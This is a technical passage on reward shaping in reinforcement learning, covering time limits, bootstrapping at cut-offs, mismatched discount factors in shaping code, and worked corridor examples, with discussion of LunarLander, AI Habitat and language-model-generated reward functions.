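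With a task limit, the time left is part of the state. Suppose the corridor task ends for good after 60 steps. An agent at d = 20 with 25 steps left can still reach the goal, and its position has a value of 8.26. With 15 steps left, the same position has a value of 0. An agent that observes only its distance cannot distinguish these situations, so it learns an average of the two values. Pardo and colleagues therefore add the remaining time to the agent's input.

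Their smallest example has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B has no exit and gives a reward of -1 per step. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that cannot observe the time can't carry out this plan, so its best option is never to jump.

Pardo and colleagues also tested larger problems, training agents on 19 simulated control tasks with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. Agents with the remaining time in their input often learned better and more stably. The difference was largest at γ = 1, where agents without it often failed badly. In one task, a one-legged robot called Hopper earned reward for moving forward and learned to throw itself forward just before the time limit. This is sensible if the task ends there, but a robot that should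 keep hopping would fall over.

Gymnasium, the standard open-source library of reinforcement learning environments, now separates the two cases. Its maintainers, the Farama Foundation, explain in *Handling Time Limits* that *termination* means the agent has reached a terminal state of the task, and *truncation* means something outside the task has stopped the episode. A task limit therefore counts as termination, and the agent's observation must include the remaining time, while a training limit counts as truncation.

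The same kind of event can be a termination or a truncation, depending on how the designer defines the task. The Farama Foundation gives a robot falling down as an example of termination and a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation. If going out of bounds is a failure that the robot should learn to avoid, the designer has to include it in the task definition so that it counts as termination.

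### Bootstrapping at a cut-off

Many learners update their values after every step instead of waiting for the rest of the episode. After a move from s to s' with reward r, they adjust the value of s towards a *target*,

r + γV(s').

Here V(s') is the learner's estimate of the discounted reward that will follow s', and using it in place of the actual future rewards is called *bootstrapping*. No reward follows a terminal state, so the target for a move into one is just r. After a truncation, the target should still include γV(s') because the agent would have kept collecting rewards. If a training limit stops an episode at step T, the target for the whole episode is the discounted reward so far plus γ^T V(s_T).

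For years the usual interface made this hard because environments returned a single signal, "done", for both kinds of ending. Learners commonly dropped the estimate V(s') whenever "done" was true. Since Gym 0.26, environments return "terminated" and "truncated" separately, and the learner should drop V(s') only when "terminated" is true. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* presents this change as a matter of the learning algorithm's correctness.

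A small gridworld from Pardo and colleagues shows what goes wrong without bootstrapping. One corner gives a reward of 50 and the opposite corner gives 20. Each move costs 1, and every episode stops after three steps. A learner that treats each stop as a true ending values the cells next to the better corner correctly, at 49. For a cell one move further out, only two thirds of the updates include the value of the next cell, so the learned value is

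−1 + ⅔ × 0.99 × 49 = 31.3.

Without the time limit, it would be 47.5. The loss recurs with each additional cell, and the agent ends up going to the nearest goal even when the better one would give a higher return despite the longer walk. When the learner bootstraps at the limit, it goes to the better goal from every cell.

Bootstrapping at the limit also had a large effect on Hopper. After training on episodes of a few hundred steps, the robot could hop for at least a million. Bootstrapping made learning from stored experience more reliable too. In a gridworld with a 200-step limit, ordinary Q-learning deteriorated quickly as the store grew, but with bootstrapping at the limit, the store's size made almost no difference. Pardo and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour determines where time runs out, so old experience contains cut-offs in places where the current agent would no longer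 run out of time.

None of these experiments used reward shaping, which can reverse the direction of the error. In the cell next to the corridor's goal, the unshaped value is 10, so a learner that fails to bootstrap there undervalues the cut-off by 10. With the potential 50 − d, the cell's shaped value is 10 − 49 = −39, so the same omission overvalues the cut-off by 39. Shaping may therefore make an agent start trying to run out of time when it would otherwise have avoided doing so.

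### Four ways to combine potential and bootstrapping

Let G be the discounted sum of the task's own rewards up to a cut-off at step T. The shaping rewards add γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to G if the code uses the ordinary potential in the last state, and −Φ(s₀) if it sets that potential to zero. A learner that bootstraps then adds the discounted shaped value of the last state, γ^T V'(s_T), where V' = V − Φ as before.

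With the ordinary potential and bootstrapping, the total is

G + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) + γ^T (V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)) = G + γ^T V(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The potential of the last state cancels, just as it does for every state in the middle of an episode. The other combinations follow by leaving out one term or both. Omitting the harmless −Φ(s₀), the totals are:

| Potential at the cut-off | Bootstrapping | Total | Effect |
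|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | G + γ^T V(s_T) | Correct for a training limit |
| Zero | No | G | Correct for a task limit |
| Ordinary | No | G + γ^T Φ(s_T) | Leaves +γ^T Φ(s_T) |
| Zero | Yes | G + γ^T V(s_T) − γ^T Φ(s_T) | Leaves −γ^T Φ(s_T) |

If the code keeps the ordinary potential but the learner doesn't bootstrap, the agent gets a bonus for being in a high-potential state when time runs out. If the code sets the potential to zero but the learner does bootstrap, the agent gets a penalty instead, because the shaped value V'(s_T) contains −Φ(s_T). That term normally cancels the potential the agent gained on arriving in s_T, but here the agent gained none, so the term stays in the total.

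The two correct combinations describe different tasks, so they are not interchangeable. Suppose the corridor has a 30-step training limit and the code uses zero potential without bootstrapping. Shaping then causes no distortion, but no agent can cover 50 cells in 30 steps, so every policy has a return of 0 and quitting scores as well as walking. The opposite mistake, bootstrapping at a task limit, credits the agent with rewards it can never collect.

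The faulty combinations arise easily because the shaping and the learning are usually in different pieces of code. For programs that still expect one signal, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* defines "done" as true if either "terminated" or "truncated" is true. If the shaping code sets the potential to zero when "done" is true, but a modern learner uses only "terminated" to decide whether to bootstrap, every training limit combines zero potential with bootstrapping. If instead the shaping code uses "terminated" and an older learner uses "done", every training limit combines the ordinary potential with no bootstrapping.

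An agent can also reach a terminal state on the same step that the time limit expires. The task has then ended, so the potential must be zero and the learner must not bootstrap, regardless of the truncation signal.

### Both errors in the corridor

The corridor here has the potential 50 − d in every cell and zero in the terminal states. The discount factor is still 0.99, and the time limits are training limits.

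With a limit of 60 steps, the agent has ten steps to spare. It can walk straight to the goal, or stop in the last cell after 49 steps and wait there until time runs out.

| Behaviour with a 60-step limit | Ordinary potential, no bootstrapping | Ordinary potential, bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 6.11 | 6.11 |
| Wait beside the goal | 26.81 | 5.47 |

The last cell has a potential of 49, and 0.99^60 is 0.547, so an agent that waits there keeps a boundary term of 26.81. An agent that enters the goal loses its accumulated shaping reward and receives only the discounted goal reward of 10. Without bootstrapping, the best policy is therefore to reach the last cell and never enter the goal. Bootstrapping changes the return from waiting by 0.547 × (10 − 49) = −21.34. This leaves 5.47, the discounted value of the goal reward to an agent that takes its final step just after the limit.

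A limit of 30 steps stops every agent before it can reach the goal. When time runs out, an agent that walks forward is at d = 20, where the value is 8.26 and the potential is 30.

| Behaviour with a 30-step limit | Zero potential, bootstrapping | Ordinary potential, bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | −16.08 | 6.11 |
| Stay at the start | 4.52 | 4.52 |
| Quit at once | 0 | 0 |

If the potential is wrongly set to zero, walking is worth 0.740 × (8.26 − 30) = −16.08. The starting cell has a potential of 0, so staying there loses nothing to the error and becomes the best policy. With the ordinary potential, walking is worth the full 6.11, even though no episode reaches the goal.

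#### Values that the learner has yet to learn

These figures apply when the *critic*, the part of the learner that estimates values, already has the correct shaped values. In practice, it learns its values from the targets that contain the error.

In the 60-step case, learning the values does not remove the problem. Consider a simple learner that cannot observe the time and averages its targets, with an agent that keeps waiting beside the goal. The agent takes 11 waiting steps per episode, and each earns a shaping reward of (0.99 − 1) × 49 = −0.49. Ten of the targets also include the discounted value of waiting, v, while the one at the limit does not. The average is

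v = −0.49 + (10/11) × 0.99v = −0.49 + 0.9v,

so v = −4.9. Entering the goal is worth 10 − 49 = −39, and the learner still prefers to wait. With bootstrapping at the limit, v would be −49 and the learner would finish.

Code that bootstraps correctly at the time limit can still fail if the critic has not learned the value of the final state. With a 30-step limit and a fixed starting cell, the agent can arrive at d = 20 but never acts there, because the episode always stops on arrival. If the critic is a table that starts at zero, its value for that cell stays at zero instead of falling to 8.26 − 30 = −21.74. The boundary term then remains, just as it would without bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues point out that bootstrapping depends on reliable predictions and recommend varying the starting states so that the agent explores enough of the task.

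#### The effect of a constant

When the learner doesn't bootstrap at the time limit, the agent's incentive to wait also depends on the constant in the potential. Raising every nonterminal potential by c lowers the return by c in an episode that ends in a terminal state, but Khabibullaev and Dandekar show that it lowers the return by only c(1 − γ^T) in an episode that stops at the limit. Without bootstrapping, a positive constant therefore favours running out of time by cγ^T.

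With the potential −d and the same 60-step limit, waiting beside the goal returns 49.45 and finishing returns 56.11, so finishing is best despite the missing bootstrap. Adding 50 to the potential lowers the return for waiting by 22.64 and the return for finishing by 50, which gives the 26.81 and 6.11 in the table. A programmer who tests the shaping code only with −d may therefore miss an error that appears when the potential is 50 − d.

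### Zero where the trajectory stops

Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever a trajectory stops, and explicitly includes trajectories that stop after a fixed number of steps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set it to zero at the goal and in lava, but keep the ordinary potential when their 324-step limit expires. Although the rules differ at the time limit, each is correct with its own treatment of the last state's value.

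Grześ works with finite episodes in which the learner gives the last state a value of zero, because the agent takes no action there. His rule therefore combines zero potential with no bootstrapping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar treat the last state as nonterminal. Their result that shaping leaves the learner's corrections unchanged assumes that the learner bootstraps correctly at the time limit.

That result concerns the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between a target and the current estimate. If the critic holds V' = V − Φ, the error on any ordinary step is

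r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ(V(s') − Φ(s')) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γV(s') − V(s).

The right-hand side is the error without shaping. The same calculation applies to the last step before a training limit if the code keeps Φ(s') and the learner bootstraps. If the code replaces Φ(s') in the shaping reward with zero, the error at that step is too low by γΦ(s').

In PPO, a mistake in one temporal-difference error also affects the advantage estimates of earlier actions. PPO usually estimates an action's advantage as a weighted sum of the temporal-difference errors from that step onward, in which the error k steps later has a weight of (γλ)^k. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the settings that Khabibullaev and Dandekar use, a mistake at the time limit has a weight of 54 per cent in the estimate for an action ten steps earlier, and about 5 per cent for an action fifty steps earlier.

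Under Grześ's rule, a cell's potential is zero on a visit where the trajectory stops there, but the cell can keep its ordinary potential when another trajectory passes through it. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, express this as a time-dependent potential that equals Φ(s) on every step before the last and zero on the last step, N, which may differ between episodes. In the corridor with a 60-step task limit, the last cell has a potential of 49 on step 59 and 0 on step 60. An agent that waits there loses its accumulated shaping reward when time runs out, and its return is 0.

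The distinction also affects how to interpret the eight-room experiment of Cipollone and colleagues, in which episodes that missed the goal ended at a time limit and learning was faster with nonzero final potentials than with zeros. If the learner bootstrapped at the time limit, using zeros was an error because it penalized the agent for getting close to the goal. If it did not bootstrap, the zeros preserved the time-limited task and the nonzero potentials added an incentive. The faster learning supports deliberately using nonzero terminal potentials only in the second case.

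### How large the error is

Either faulty combination changes the return from the start of an episode by γ^T Φ(s_T) in size. With a discount factor below 1, this shrinks as the limit grows:

| Limit T | γ^T at γ = 0.99 | γ^T at γ = 0.999 | γ^T at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.547 | 0.942 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.134 | 0.819 | 1 |
| 324 | 0.039 | 0.723 | 1 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.606 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | 1 |

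A limit of 1,000 steps makes the error negligible at γ = 0.99 for potentials of ordinary size, but at γ = 0.999 the error is more than a third of the potential. The error also depends on the size of the potential. In the experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar, the potential is −1 at the start and the goal gives at most 1, so a factor of 0.039 does little harm. In the corridor, a potential of 49 and a limit of 200 steps would leave a boundary term of 6.57, which is more than the 6.11 for finishing. Without bootstrapping, walking to the goal is the best policy from the start state only if the limit is at least 208 steps.

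Even then, a long time limit makes finishing the better choice only if the agent reaches the last cell early. An agent in that cell with k steps left can collect 10 at once by finishing or keep 49 × 0.99^k by waiting. Waiting is better whenever k is 158 or less, however long the episode is. An untrained agent that wanders for most of the episode will often arrive that late.

#### Potentials as hints beyond the horizon

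Some designers keep the potential at a cut-off because they want it to influence the agent's choice of action. An online planner looks a few steps ahead, takes the best first action and then plans again. When the horizon is short, the planner misses rewards just beyond it. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, Eck, Soh and colleagues used a potential to guide agents that cannot observe the full state toward these rewards.

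In one of Eck and colleagues' tests, an agent explores a grid of rocks. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving. A planner with a short horizon tended to take the certain reward for leaving. A potential that discouraged the agent from leaving while it was still unsure about the rocks greatly increased the reward it earned from the task itself. All three potentials they tried helped at the shortest horizons, and at longer horizons none did significantly worse than planning without shaping.

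This can work because, with the ordinary potential and no bootstrapping, the total is G + γ^T Φ(s_T), which is what a learner would compute if it bootstrapped with Φ in place of V. Compared with the correct total for a training limit, the error is γ^T (Φ(s_T) − V(s_T)), which is small when the potential is close to the true value. If the corridor's potential were the optimal value 10 × 0.99^(d−1), waiting beside the goal under the 60-step limit would return 5.47 even without bootstrapping. The potential 50 − d produces a large error because it assigns 49 to the last cell, which is worth only 10.

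According to Grześ and to Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues' *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024), Eck and colleagues proved in a longer 2016 paper that policy invariance holds in the limit as the planning horizon approaches infinity. Eck and colleagues also gave a condition under which the best policies with and without shaping differ at a finite horizon. The limit result is reassuring for a planner that can look far ahead, but it does not guarantee policy invariance at any particular horizon.

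*Information Particle Filter Tree* (Fischer and Taş, 2020) relies on the potential-based shaping result to argue that its planner's policy is also optimal without shaping in an endless task. However, the planner's search stops at a maximum depth and counts nothing beyond it, so some of the potential remains at any finite depth. The argument is exact only as the depth goes to infinity.

#### Reaching the goal within the limit

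Canonaco and colleagues study the error for tasks with a goal and argue that it can be harmless even at a short horizon. They prove that shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the H-step limit, even with no correction for the boundary term.

Suppose that the only reward is R at the goal, and that an agent arrives after h steps. Apart from the starting potential, its shaped return is

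γ^(h−1) R + γ^h Φ(goal).

If the goal's potential is positive, both terms are larger when the agent arrives sooner, so shaping does not change the order. An agent that fails to arrive keeps γ^H Φ(s_H), which is at most what a successful agent gets from the goal's potential, provided no state has a higher potential than the goal.

That last assumption appears in the proof but not in the theorem's statement, and a zero potential at the goal violates it. In the corridor, the potential rises to 49 and then drops to 0 at the goal. As a result, with a 60-step limit, waiting returns 26.81 and finishing returns 6.11. If the goal's potential were 50 instead, finishing would return 36.36 and be the best choice again. A designer who relies on this theorem therefore has to keep the goal's potential high, which breaks the rule that terminal states have zero potential.

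The argument also assumes that a failing policy runs until the time limit. If the agent can quit, it may receive a high terminal potential after one step, before discounting has reduced it. This is how quitting beat walking under the potential 150 − d. If two policies reach the goal only some of the time, which one ranks higher can depend on the potential of the states where they fail.

Canonaco and colleagues tested the idea in the eight-room task, with a 70-step limit and a discount factor of 0.98. Across ten runs, a single Q-learner with the uncorrected shaping learned better than the two-learner method of Cipollone and colleagues. At these settings γ^T is 0.24, so discounting alone had not made the boundary term negligible. The result shows that a suitable potential can guide an agent well despite that term. But the theorem does not strictly cover this environment, because 4 per cent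 of actions fail at random and bad luck may keep a policy from finishing within the limit.

#### A bound on the horizon

For tasks without a single goal, Canonaco and colleagues derive a horizon that is long enough to preserve the ranking of policies in the endless task. They assume that γ is below 1, that rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and that potentials lie between 0 and Φ_max. The condition is

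H > log_γ [ Δ / (Φ_max + R_max / (1 − γ)) ].

Here Δ is the smallest nonzero difference in expected return between any two policies. If only the best policy matters, Δ can be the difference between the best and the second-best policy, which gives a shorter horizon. The term Φ_max accounts for the leftover potential, and R_max / (1 − γ) accounts for the rewards missed after the cut-off.

Among corridor policies that always take the same action in a given cell, the best one returns 6.11, and every other one stops somewhere and returns 0, so Δ = 6.11. With Φ_max = 49 and R_max = 10, the bound requires at least 512 steps. The exact threshold of 208 is much lower, partly because the bound allows for a reward of 10 on every step after the limit.

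No finite horizon satisfies the bound's condition if policies can choose actions at random. An agent could walk forward with a probability of 99.9 per cent in each cell, or 99.99 per cent, and come arbitrarily close to the best return, so the smallest difference Δ is zero. Many learners, including PPO, train such policies. For them, the bound can at best show that clearly worse policies stay worse.

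At γ = 1, a longer limit does not help. The boundary term is the full potential of the last state, so without bootstrapping the return in the corridor is 49 for waiting beside the goal and 10 for finishing, whether the limit is 60 steps or a million. Undiscounted returns are a natural choice for a task limit because a fixed number of steps keeps the return finite, as Pardo and colleagues note. In that case the agent should observe the time left, and the code should set the potential to zero at the limit without bootstrapping, which removes the boundary term exactly for an episode of any length.

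## Using the agent's discount factor in the shaping reward

The discount factor γ usually belongs to the learner's settings, while the environment or a wrapper around it computes the shaping reward. Nothing forces the two pieces of code to use the same number. Call the number in the shaping code the *shaping discount*, γ_s. The code then pays

γ_s Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ_s − γ)Φ(s').

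The bracketed expression is the correct shaping reward. The remainder is the *mismatch term*, an extra reward of (γ_s − γ)Φ(s') for every step into s'.

### What the mismatch adds to the return

Suppose that the code sets the potential to zero in terminal states, so no boundary term is left. If G is the ordinary return, the shaped return of an episode of T steps is

G − Φ(s₀) + (γ_s − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + … + γ^(T−2) Φ(s_{T−1})].

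The boundary term appears once per episode and shrinks as the episode gets longer, whereas the mismatch term appears at every step and can add up over a long episode. An agent that stays forever in a state with potential Φ collects a total of (γ_s − γ)Φ / (1 − γ) from the mismatch term. If the code leaves the discount out of the shaping reward, so that γ_s = 1, this total equals Φ.

After the end of an episode the agent collects nothing more, so the sign of the mismatch term decides whether it gains by carrying on or by stopping:

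| Shaping discount | Positive potential | Negative potential |
|---|---|---|
| Above the agent's γ | Bonus per step: prolong the episode | Charge per step: end the episode |
| Below the agent's γ | Charge per step: end the episode | Bonus per step: prolong the episode |

If the potential is positive in some states and negative in others, the incentive changes sign as the agent moves between them. In a task that never ends, the agent cannot change the task's length, so only the differences between potentials matter. A shaping discount that is too high then favours states with high potentials, and one that is too low favours states with low potentials.

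Grześ reaches the same point through the linear programme for discounted tasks without an end. Let N(s) be the expected number of times that the agent is in state s, counting a visit at step t as γ^t. Let A(s) be the expected number of arrivals in s, each with the weight of the step on which the agent set out. A visit is either the start of the episode or an arrival one step later, so

N(s) = μ(s) + γA(s),

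where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Correct shaping adds up to the sum over all states of Φ(s)[γA(s) − N(s)], and the constraint turns this into the sum of −Φ(s)μ(s). The policy has dropped out. If the code pays Φ(s') − Φ(s) instead, the factor in the bracket is A(s) − N(s), and substituting the constraint leaves

(1 − γ)/γ × the sum of Φ(s)N(s),

plus a fixed starting term. The agent controls N(s), so an optimiser can raise this sum by moving visits to states with high potentials.

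### The corridor with the wrong discount

The agent in the corridor has γ = 0.99. Suppose the shaping code omits the discount and uses Φ(s') − Φ(s) as the shaping reward, where Φ is zero in both terminal states and 50 − d everywhere else.

In the last cell, the potential is 49. Entering the goal gives a reward of 10 − 49 = −39, and waiting gives 49 − 49 = 0 per step, so the agent waits forever. Under correct shaping, each waiting step would give −0.49, and waiting forever would give a discounted total of −49, so entering the goal would be better by 10. The mismatch term adds 0.49 to each waiting step, which cancels the penalty for waiting.

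With the potential −d and the same discounts, the agent makes the opposite mistake and quits at the start, which still gives it 50 immediately. Walking takes it through 49 cells with negative potentials. The mismatch term subtracts 0.49 when it arrives in the first of them and 0.01 when it arrives in the last, for a discounted total of 10.50. This lowers the shaped return for walking from 56.11 to 45.61, which is below 50 because the amount subtracted exceeds the goal's value at the start, 6.11.

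The agent would walk to the goal instead of quitting if the goal reward were above about 17.2, because walking yields 39.50 in shaping plus 0.611 times the goal reward. A shorter corridor would also hide the fault, since an agent with a goal reward of 10 still walks to the goal from 39 cells away or fewer.

Oddly, neither failure occurs if the programmer also forgets to set the terminal potential to zero. The last column of the table gives the results when a quitting agent keeps the potential of its cell and the goal has the potential at d = 0:

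| Behaviour, with γ_s = 1 | 50 − d, zero at the end | −d, zero at the end | Either, last value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 15.05 | 45.61 | 45.61 |
| Wait beside the goal | 38.89 | 38.89 | 38.89 |
| Quit at once | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the agent earns 1 for each cell of progress, and walking to the goal is best. Setting the terminal potential to zero is correct, but on its own it makes the missing discount more harmful. With the potential 50 − d, a zero terminal potential changes the final shaping reward from +1 to −49, and the agent can avoid this loss by never finishing. Fixing only the terminal potential in old code may therefore break a working agent, so the programmer should fix the discount in the same change.

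In the third case, the code was correct at first. The shaping used the potential −d and a discount of 0.99, which matched the agent's γ. Someone then raised the agent's γ to 0.999 to make it look further ahead, but left the shaping discount at 0.99. Staying at the start still earns 0.5 per step, which now adds up to 0.5 / 0.001 = 500. The mismatch accounts for 450 of this. Walking to the goal earns 70.37 and quitting earns 50, so the agent stands still. Walking would be the better choice only if the goal reward were more than 461.

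This error is so much larger because the mismatch accumulates over a longer horizon. The error from staying in a state forever is the state's potential times (γ_s − γ) / (1 − γ). If the shaping reward omits the discount (γ_s = 1), that factor is always 1. Here it is −9, and with a shaping discount of 0.99 its size grows without limit as the agent's γ approaches 1.

### Progress rewards in standard environments

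Many environments reward progress with the undiscounted difference Φ(s') − Φ(s). In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) credits the 1999 theorem with changing how everybody does shaping, then adds that in practice "sometimes the discount is skipped".

Parr gives an intuitive justification for the plain difference in the undiscounted case. If the rewards around every closed loop sum to zero, an agent can't gain reward by going in circles. With discounting, the order of the rewards matters. Suppose an agent steps up in potential by J and then steps back. It gains J, but the loss one step later counts as only 0.99J. Repeating this forever gives a total reward of about half of J, which is positive but doesn't grow without limit as the bicycle bonus did.

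One widely used example is LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land between two flags. Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of version 2, computes a potential from the craft's state:

- minus 100 times its distance from the landing pad,
- minus 100 times its speed,
- minus 100 times its tilt,
- plus 10 for each leg that touches the ground.

Distance and speed are in the environment's scaled units. On each step, the code subtracts the previous value from the new one without discounting, then deducts a penalty for fuel use.

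The craft starts about 1.41 units above the pad, so its potential is below −141 even before counting speed and tilt. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the mismatch term is about −1.41 on the first frame, compared with a fuel penalty of 0.3 for a frame with the main engine on. According to the sign table, this pushes the agent to end the episode. That probably helps in a landing task, and a crash has a separate penalty of 100.

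The last step departs from potential-based shaping in another way. When the episode ends, the code replaces the whole reward with +100 for coming to rest or −100 for crashing or leaving the screen. This drops the final shaping reward, as in the rule that Grześ proposed in 2010 and later withdrew, so the potential of the state just before the terminal one stays in the return.

The documentation for version 3 of Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, the current version, describes the same reward terms and lists no change to the reward since version 2. An episode's score is the undiscounted sum of its rewards, and a score of 200 counts as a solution. The missing discount is not simply a bug, because γ = 1 for that score and the plain difference is therefore correct. The mismatch appears only when someone trains a discounted agent on these rewards, and the environment's code has no access to that agent's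 discount factor. LunarLander also has no separate task reward to preserve, because the progress terms are part of the official score.

AI Habitat simulates robots in buildings. Its documentation page *habitat.tasks.nav.nav.DistanceToGoalReward class* gives the reward as −(new_distance − previous_distance), which is the plain difference for the potential −d. An agent that stops early keeps the potential of the place where it stopped, so the formula by itself behaves like the last column of the corridor table. If a user added the zero terminal potential and trained with γ = 0.99, stopping at once would earn a reward equal to the starting distance, as quitting did in the corridor.

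### Reward code written by language models

Language models now write shaping rewards too. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave a model a description of the task, asked it for a Python reward function, and trained a PPO agent on that function with γ = 0.99. In some conditions, they returned the training results to the model for up to three revisions. They state that the generated rewards "do not enforce the discount correction" and may include other terms, such as penalties for standing still, so they do not claim that these rewards guarantee policy invariance.

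The interface makes the omission likely because it doesn't pass γ to the generated function. The function receives the observation, the action, the task's reward, the two end-of-episode signals, some information about the environment and a dictionary it can use as memory. It could store the last potential in the dictionary and compute a difference, but the model would have to hard-code a value for γ, which would be wrong as soon as anyone changed the agent's discount factor.

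Wang and colleagues also warn that bonuses the agent can collect on every step may favour long episodes or a delayed ending. A bonus given only once, such as one for picking up a key, cannot accumulate, though it may still change which path the agent prefers. They read through failed reward functions and found two common faults: some let the agent accumulate shaping reward without completing the task, and others were based on a misunderstanding of the interface.

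The model-written rewards greatly raised the success rate in one task and lowered it in another. In DoorKey-8×8, a gridworld where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, agents succeeded in 2.3 per cent of episodes without shaping and 97.6 per cent with revised rewards. In LavaGap-S5, where the agent must get past lava, they succeeded in 64.4 per cent of episodes without shaping and 38.2 per cent with a single unrevised reward function. These comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of the discount, because no condition added the missing γ to an otherwise identical reward.

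One of Wang and colleagues' automatic checks flags an agent whose average shaped reward is above 0.5 while its success rate is below 20 per cent. It would catch all three corridor failures, because the agents that wait, quit or stand still all collect large rewards without ever reaching the goal. It would also flag a correctly shaped agent that has not yet learned the task, because quitting earns 50 with the potential −d even when the code is right. Wang and colleagues describe the check as a rule of thumb, not proof that the agent is exploiting the reward.

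### Searches and schedules that change γ

Experimenters have good reasons to change γ. *Reward Tweaking* (Tessler and Mannor, 2020) compares agents trained on the Hopper robot with discounts from 0.9 to 1, all scored on undiscounted reward. Performance was best around 0.99. Below that, the agents planned over too short a horizon, and above it, learning became unstable. Tessler and Mannor point out that tuning γ changes the task, since a different γ may have a different optimal policy.

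A search that changes the agent's γ and leaves the shaping code alone changes the shaping error as well. In the corridor with the potential −d and a fixed shaping discount of 0.99, it would produce these values at the start:

| Agent's γ | Walk to the goal | Quit at once | Stay at the start | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 44.61 | 50 | 25 | Quit |
| 0.99 | 56.11 | 50 | 50 | Walk |
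| 0.995 | 63.48 | 50 | 100 | Stay |
| 0.999 | 70.37 | 50 | 500 | Stay |

Without shaping, walking to the goal is optimal at all four values of γ, and its lead grows with γ. With the fixed discount in the shaping code, the agent walks to the goal only if its own γ is between about 0.985 and 0.991. The search would therefore make 0.99 look like the best discount for this task and the agent look very sensitive to γ, but the fixed discount causes both results.

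The same danger arises when γ changes during a single run. Some training programs raise it gradually, and Tessler and Mannor describe earlier work in which the learner adjusts γ itself. If γ starts at 0.99 and the shaping discount stays fixed at that value, the two match at first. Training would look healthy until γ passed about 0.991, when staying at the start would become the better policy. An experimenter might easily blame the failure on the instability that high discounts are known for.

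If γ changes during training, reading its current value in the shaping code is enough for learners that discard their data after each update. A replay buffer, however, holds shaped rewards computed with the γ in use when the agent collected them. The learner can instead store each transition's task reward and two potentials separately, and compute the shaping reward with the current γ each time it uses the transition.

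### Actions that last several steps

Some agents choose actions that take more than one time step, such as "walk to the next door". If an action lasts k steps, the learner discounts everything that follows it by γ^k. The potential of the next state therefore needs the same factor:

F = γ^k Φ(s') − Φ(s).

If an action lasts k steps, code that uses γ instead of γ^k in the shaping reward sets the discount too high, which leaves a mismatch term of (γ − γ^k)Φ(s'). This term grows with k, so the agent may choose long actions over short ones for reasons unrelated to the task.

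Suppose that the agent in the corridor can also wait for ten steps at once. In the last cell, where the potential 50 − d is 49, the shaping reward for one such wait should be 0.99^10 × 49 − 49 = −4.69. If the shaping reward uses γ instead of γ^10, it is only −0.49. Repeating the ten-step wait forever then gives a return of −5.12, while entering the goal still gives −39, so the agent waits. Repeating the single-step wait forever still gives the correct return of −49, so a test that uses only the old actions would not reveal the error.

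Learners that add up rewards over n ordinary steps before bootstrapping need no change to the code, because each step already has its own shaping reward and the discounted sum of the shaping rewards is γ^n Φ(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

Frame skipping can cause the opposite problem. A wrapper repeats the agent's action for several frames and returns the summed reward as one step, which the agent discounts by one γ. If the shaping code runs on every frame inside the wrapper, it subtracts an extra (1 − γ)Φ for each intermediate frame. Shaping code placed outside the wrapper avoids this because it evaluates the potential only in states where the agent makes a decision.

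### Which discount is the agent's

In some of the most common actor-critic algorithms, it isn't obvious which number is the agent's discount factor. For a discounted objective, the theory uses γ in two places. The critic discounts future rewards by γ, and the update to the actor, which chooses the actions, is weighted by γ^t at step t, so that later steps in an episode count for less. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) reports that practitioners usually keep the critic's discounting but drop the actor's γ^t weight, as in PPO. The paper repeats an earlier conclusion that what the resulting update optimises is an open problem.

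They consider two interpretations. In the first, the true objective is the undiscounted return, which is how most people score their agents, and the discount in the critic is a deliberate bias that makes learning easier. They tested PPO on six simulated robot tasks with critic discounts from 0.95 to 1, averaging over 30 runs. The best value was always below 1. A discount below 1 reduces the noise in the critic's targets, and their further experiments suggest it also makes the value function easier for a neural network to represent.

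In the second interpretation, the true objective is discounted and omitting the weight γ^t is an error that happens to help, perhaps because the late steps give the network useful extra training. Zhang and colleagues built environments where the reward changes sign after a certain time, so that late steps differ from early ones. The version with the weight did better in these environments.

Under the first interpretation, a shaping discount of 1 fails even though it matches the undiscounted objective. Suppose the corridor task has a real limit of 1,000 steps and the potential is 50 − d, with zero at the goal and at the limit. With γ_s = 1, an agent in the last cell with 900 steps left gets an undiscounted return of −39 if it finishes and −49 if it waits until the limit, so finishing is correctly better by 10. But the critic discounts by 0.99 per step, which shrinks the loss of 49 at the limit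 to less than 0.01. It therefore values waiting at almost 0 and finishing at −39, so the actor learns to wait.

The shaping code should use the critic's discount under either interpretation. If it does, and the critic has learned the shaped values V − Φ, the temporal-difference errors are the same as without shaping. The actor's update multiplies these errors by a weight, so shaping leaves the update unchanged whether or not that weight includes γ^t. If the actor uses Q-values instead, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the Q-value of every action in a state, which leaves the average update unchanged for any weight that does not depend on the action.

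Shaping with the agent's discount factor does not change the algorithm's target, even though nobody can say exactly what that target is. If the algorithm would have learned a poor policy without shaping, correct shaping does not guarantee a better one. The parameter λ in PPO's advantage estimates does not affect which discount factor to use for shaping, because the temporal-difference errors it weights already contain γ.

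### Agents that do not discount by a constant factor

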